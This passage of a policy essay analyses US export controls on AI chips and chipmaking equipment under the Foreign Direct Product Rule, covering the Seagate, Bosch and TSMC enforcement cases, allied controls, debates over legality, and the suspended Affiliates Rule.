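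This is an end-use rule, not a new version of the FDPR. BIS requires a licence for the chip rather than for the computing, and its authority over a chip made in Taiwan comes from the AI-chip version of the FDPR. This approach suits shipments to a new data centre better than it suits chips already in Malaysia whose operator signs up a Chinese customer. Nothing crosses a border in the second case, but the operator needs a licence because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of the existing controls. That is a fair description of its purpose, since Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to receive the chips anywhere in the world, but it does not fit easily with what BIS told the industry in 2009.

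The supplier's duty depends on what it knows about a data centre's customers, which can be hard to establish. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of the chips' users, according to Al Jazeera's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. This is an ordinary destination-based licence requirement, but it depends heavily on the worldwide scope that BIS kept from the diffusion rule. None of the five countries was on the 2023 list. Under the 2023 scope, a chip designed by a Singapore company and made by a Taiwanese foundry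 could have gone to a Brazilian-owned data centre without being subject to the EAR, so a licence requirement for Brazil would not have applied to it.

Finally, BIS made the foundry presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence, which now include Singapore. Our company there needs a licence to bring its own AI chips home from Taiwan. If it also designs a car chip that uses an advanced process but is far less powerful than an H100, its foundry now has fewer ways to show that the car chip is not an AI chip.

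## What enforcement, allied responses and legal challenges show

The best-documented enforcement case under the FDPR involves hard drives, not AI chips. Between August 2020 and September 2021, the American company Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary supplied 7,420,496 drives to Huawei or in deals involving Huawei, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, issued in April 2023. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion. Seagate had no licence for the sales, and BIS fined it $300 million.

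### How a hard drive came under US law

Seagate's drives were EAR99 goods, as Sussman (2024) explains in *Seagate's $300M Lesson*. Before 2020, Seagate could sell foreign-made drives like these to Huawei without a U.S. export license.

Its factories used an automated laser system to check the disks for tiny pits, bumps and particles. The system's manufacturer had built it with American 3E991 technology, so BIS counted it as a "major component" of the factory. This brought the finished drives under US law whenever Huawei was involved, even though the system only inspected the disks. BIS made the same argument about machines that etched and coated parts of the drives in Northern Ireland and Thailand.

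Seagate had assumed that only the last stage of manufacturing counted. One of its equipment suppliers sent it a notice to the contrary in January 2021, but Seagate continued the shipments for another eight months. In an October 2022 filing to the US financial regulator, it still maintained that its drives were not subject to the EAR, Export Compliance Daily reported. It admitted the conduct when it settled six months later. Because it settled, no court had to decide whether one inspection machine is a major component of a factory, so the case shows only how BIS reads the rule.

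The case also shows how quickly the rule changed other companies' behaviour. Seagate was one of only three companies in the world that could make these drives, and it became Huawei's sole supplier after the other two publicly stopped selling to Huawei within weeks. Seagate's hard drive sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020, and it moved supply away from an American customer to meet the demand.

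Seagate's fine was 27 percent of the value of the sales. BIS (2023) estimated that this was more than twice the company's net profit on them, and called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. BIS also imposed but suspended a five-year ban on Seagate's exports, which it can activate if the company misses a payment or an audit.

In a more recent case, BIS (2026) announced in June 2026 that the German engineering group Bosch would pay $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software. The Department of Justice, which declined to prosecute, said that two subsidiaries outside the United States had made the sales. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) presents the outcome as evidence that companies benefit from reporting violations voluntarily, as Bosch did. But Bosch's fine was half the value of its sales, a much higher share than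 Seagate's, so the main benefit was probably avoiding a criminal case. Bosch's decision to report itself to Washington contrasts with the pipeline dispute of 1982, when European governments told their companies to defy American controls.

Both cases were fairly easy to detect. Seagate announced at an investor conference that it expected to keep selling to Huawei, and Bosch came forward. We can't learn much from either case about what happens when a buyer hides.

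### The TSMC chip in Huawei's processor

In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or better that could be used for AI.

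There was little doubt that US law could reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but whether TSMC knew that Huawei was involved was a harder legal question. If Sophgo was a front for Huawei, a foundry that checked only the name on the order would have missed Huawei's involvement.

TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) reports that analysts estimated there were nearly 3 million chips of the matching design. Anonymous sources told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, over three times Seagate's fine. No fine or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026.

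This case shows that the most far-reaching version of the rule then in force, backed by the threat of enormous fines, did not stop a very large number of chips from being made, though one case cannot show how often this happens. The public evidence came from a private laboratory that examined a finished Huawei product long after the chips had left Taiwan.

BIS responded by putting more of the burden on foundries, through the January 2025 presumption that advanced chips are AI chips and the tighter version of November 2026. Morales (2026) writes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that under the tighter version, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance, and that TSMC reportedly held back chips made with 16- and 14-nanometre processes that are about a decade old. The rule threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and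 cars. BIS may catch more disguised orders this way, but only by delaying many legitimate ones.

Smuggling finished chips is a separate problem. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These figures cover only what officials found, so a rise could reflect more smuggling or better policing. The statement also describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, that began in 2024 and had become a criminal inquiry. BIS agents visited the company's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officials in June 2025. American law may apply to a chip in Singapore, but American officials can check whether it is still there much more easily with the local government's help.

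### Wolf's case for acting with allies

Kevin Wolf objects to unilateral controls mainly because they usually become less effective over time. If the United States stops an American company from selling something to China, a foreign competitor can make the sale instead. China still gets the product, and the competitor has more money to spend on research. The FDPR delays this by also covering competitors that use American tools. But it gives those competitors a reason to replace the tools, and once they do, the United States has lost both the business and its jurisdiction over them.

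Seagate's case fits the short-term part of this argument. When its rivals obeyed the rule, the company that replaced them as Huawei's supplier was American, and after Seagate stopped, Huawei had no fourth manufacturer to turn to. A unilateral rule can work well for a while in an industry with three suppliers, all cautious about US law. Whether it still works after ten years depends on how hard the American machines are to replace, which we can't judge from this case.

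Wolf's remedy is a new group of close allies that make the most important technologies. Each would adopt the same controls under its own law, so a company would gain nothing by avoiding American tools. He wants a new group because the existing arrangements were set up to control items connected to particular weapons, and because Russia can block decisions in one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus.

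In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare today's controls on China with CoCom. They think agreement was difficult during the Cold War and is more difficult now, so such a group may not be easy to form. Allied governments would be asking their companies to give up far more than they did then. The Soviet Union was a minor customer for Western electronics companies, while China is one of the largest markets for ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on chips, and for its Japanese counterparts.

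The comparison therefore supports Wolf's view that allies matter, but it makes his remedy look less attainable. Still, history can only show what made cooperation easier or harder in the past. One reason it was easier in 1949 is that allies could not get some American technology elsewhere, which is still partly true in chipmaking.

### Did the threat bring allies along?

Chipmaking equipment is the best test of allied responses, because American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the advanced end of the market. BIS restricted exports of American equipment in October 2022. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines that September. Both governments used their own laws, and neither named China as the target.

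In December 2024 BIS created two more versions of the FDPR, both for equipment. One covers advanced machines bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries. The other covers a wider range of equipment going to certain Chinese chip factories on the Entity List. Equipment shipped from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, was exempt from the American licence requirement, but equipment shipped from South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore was not.

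The exemption looks like a concession to Wolf's argument, since BIS left the decisions to allies that had controls of their own. Another reading is that the FDPR, combined with the exemption, gives allies a reason to adopt controls, because Washington will license their companies' sales if they don't. In July 2024, the press reported that American officials had warned Japan and the Netherlands that the US might use the FDPR against their companies. The Dutch government extended its licensing to more ASML machines in September, and BIS issued the exemption three months later.

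BIS had done something similar in its 2022 rules on Russia, which exempted countries that had committed to substantially similar controls (Voetelink, 2023, *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*). Voetelink thinks the exemption was probably meant to prevent the kind of protest that followed the pipeline controls of 1982.

The threat probably had some influence on the allied controls, but the sequence of events doesn't prove that it caused them. Sussman writes that Japan and the Netherlands adjusted their policies in recognition of the FDPR, but gives no evidence. The first Dutch and Japanese controls preceded the equipment versions of the rule by more than a year, and the invasion of Ukraine gave allies their own strong reason to restrict trade with Russia.

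Taiwan, which had no exemption, has moved more slowly. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that as late as June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. The government was considering restrictions to match the American ones, but its leaders were uneasy about constraining the industry behind the island's stock market boom. By October it was planning five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. This followed a tariff deal with the United States, so trade pressure may have mattered as much as export control law. A Taiwanese criminal law would give local prosecutors a reason to look for violations, which the FDPR alone cannot do.

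### Is the rule legal?

International law lets a state regulate conduct abroad only if it has a genuine connection to that conduct. Voetelink, a Dutch legal scholar, relies on the protective principle, which allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. He rejects nationality, the more obvious basis, because goods and technology, unlike people and companies, have no nationality.

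On that basis he finds the rules generally defensible. The National Security version is the simplest case, since both the technology and the product are controlled for national security reasons. He justifies the Huawei version by citing the fear that Huawei's network equipment could contain secret "backdoors" for Chinese intelligence, a modern form of espionage. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because the espionage risk comes from equipment that Huawei sells, while the rule restricts what Huawei can buy, including hard drives for use in China. A better argument would be that the rule weakens the company as a whole, though that is only loosely related to preventing espionage.

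Voetelink is more hesitant about the 2022 rules on AI chips and supercomputers. He calls it a big step from guarding against espionage to restricting a rival's technological development, but accepts that China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military strengthens the American case. He wants the United States to explain how each extension of the rule protects its security, and thinks this would persuade other countries better than exempting a few of them. He also warns against treating other countries' silence as consent.

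Teter (2026) accepts as legitimate the older versions of the rule and the AI-chip version's focus on specified products, but objects to the Entity List versions because they apply to goods of any kind. On Teter's reading, a French company could need a licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to Inspur, a Chinese computer company, because of how the vacuum cleaner's chips were made. Teter argues that if such goods were dangerous, BIS would have put them on the control list.

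That argument depends on the product being the source of danger, whereas the Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. Teter grants that the United States could reasonably withhold any useful product from a missile manufacturer. The disagreement is over whether Huawei and hundreds of other companies, many of them mainly commercial, are dangerous enough to justify the same treatment.

Teter relies on a 2019 World Trade Organization panel ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. The panel let governments define their own essential security interests, but required them to do so in good faith and not to pass off trade interests as security. Voetelink mostly asks whether the United States gave a security reason for each rule, and finds that it did, while Teter asks whether the reason is sincere, and concludes that the Entity List versions of the rule probably breach international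 law or soon will.

Teter's second argument concerns the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". In Teter's view, this lets BIS control goods that US law already reached, but not extend that reach at will. Under the act, unilateral controls should also be limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, and American courts prefer readings of a statute that don't conflict with international law. Voetelink disagrees, arguing that Congress clearly meant the act to apply abroad. The words "foreign policy" also weaken Teter's case, since they give BIS more room than a statute limited to security would.

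Neither argument is likely to get a full hearing. The International Court of Justice could take such a case only with American consent. The World Trade Organization could rule, but the losing government could appeal to a body that has no judges because the United States has blocked their appointment, leaving the dispute unresolved. In American courts, a company would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. In a 2022 case that Teter discusses, a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, and a federal appeals court read the statute broadly. A company can also challenge a penalty, but Seagate and Bosch both settled.

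### The Affiliates Rule as a test

On 30 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Teter estimates that this would have added tens of thousands of companies, and shows that the threshold poorly fits the stated aim of stopping goods from being passed on. The rule would cover a firm owned half by a British investor and half by fifty different listed companies, none of which could control it, but not a firm owned 49 percent by one listed company and the rest by thousands of small shareholders.

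BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a deal in which China eased its restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In December 2026 the rule therefore remains in the regulations but has no effect. China also suspended its own controls for another two months to implement what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

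Teter sees the bargain as evidence of bad faith, reasoning that a government would not trade away a restriction that its security really required. The bargain is good evidence that Washington could do without the rule for a while. But governments often bargain over security measures, as they do in arms control treaties, and the concession the United States obtained was partly a security benefit, because rare earths go into missiles and fighter aircraft as well as consumer goods.

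The suspension fares worse against Voetelink's standard. In the 2026 notice, BIS did not explain what security purpose the rule serves or why it could wait another two months. It used an exemption in the 2018 act to skip public consultation, and said that future rulemaking would take into account the comments it had already received. A suspension needs less justification than a new restriction, since it leaves foreign companies freer. But if BIS lets the rule take effect in January, it will apply American law to thousands more foreign companies, and it will need to justify that much more specifically than it has so far.
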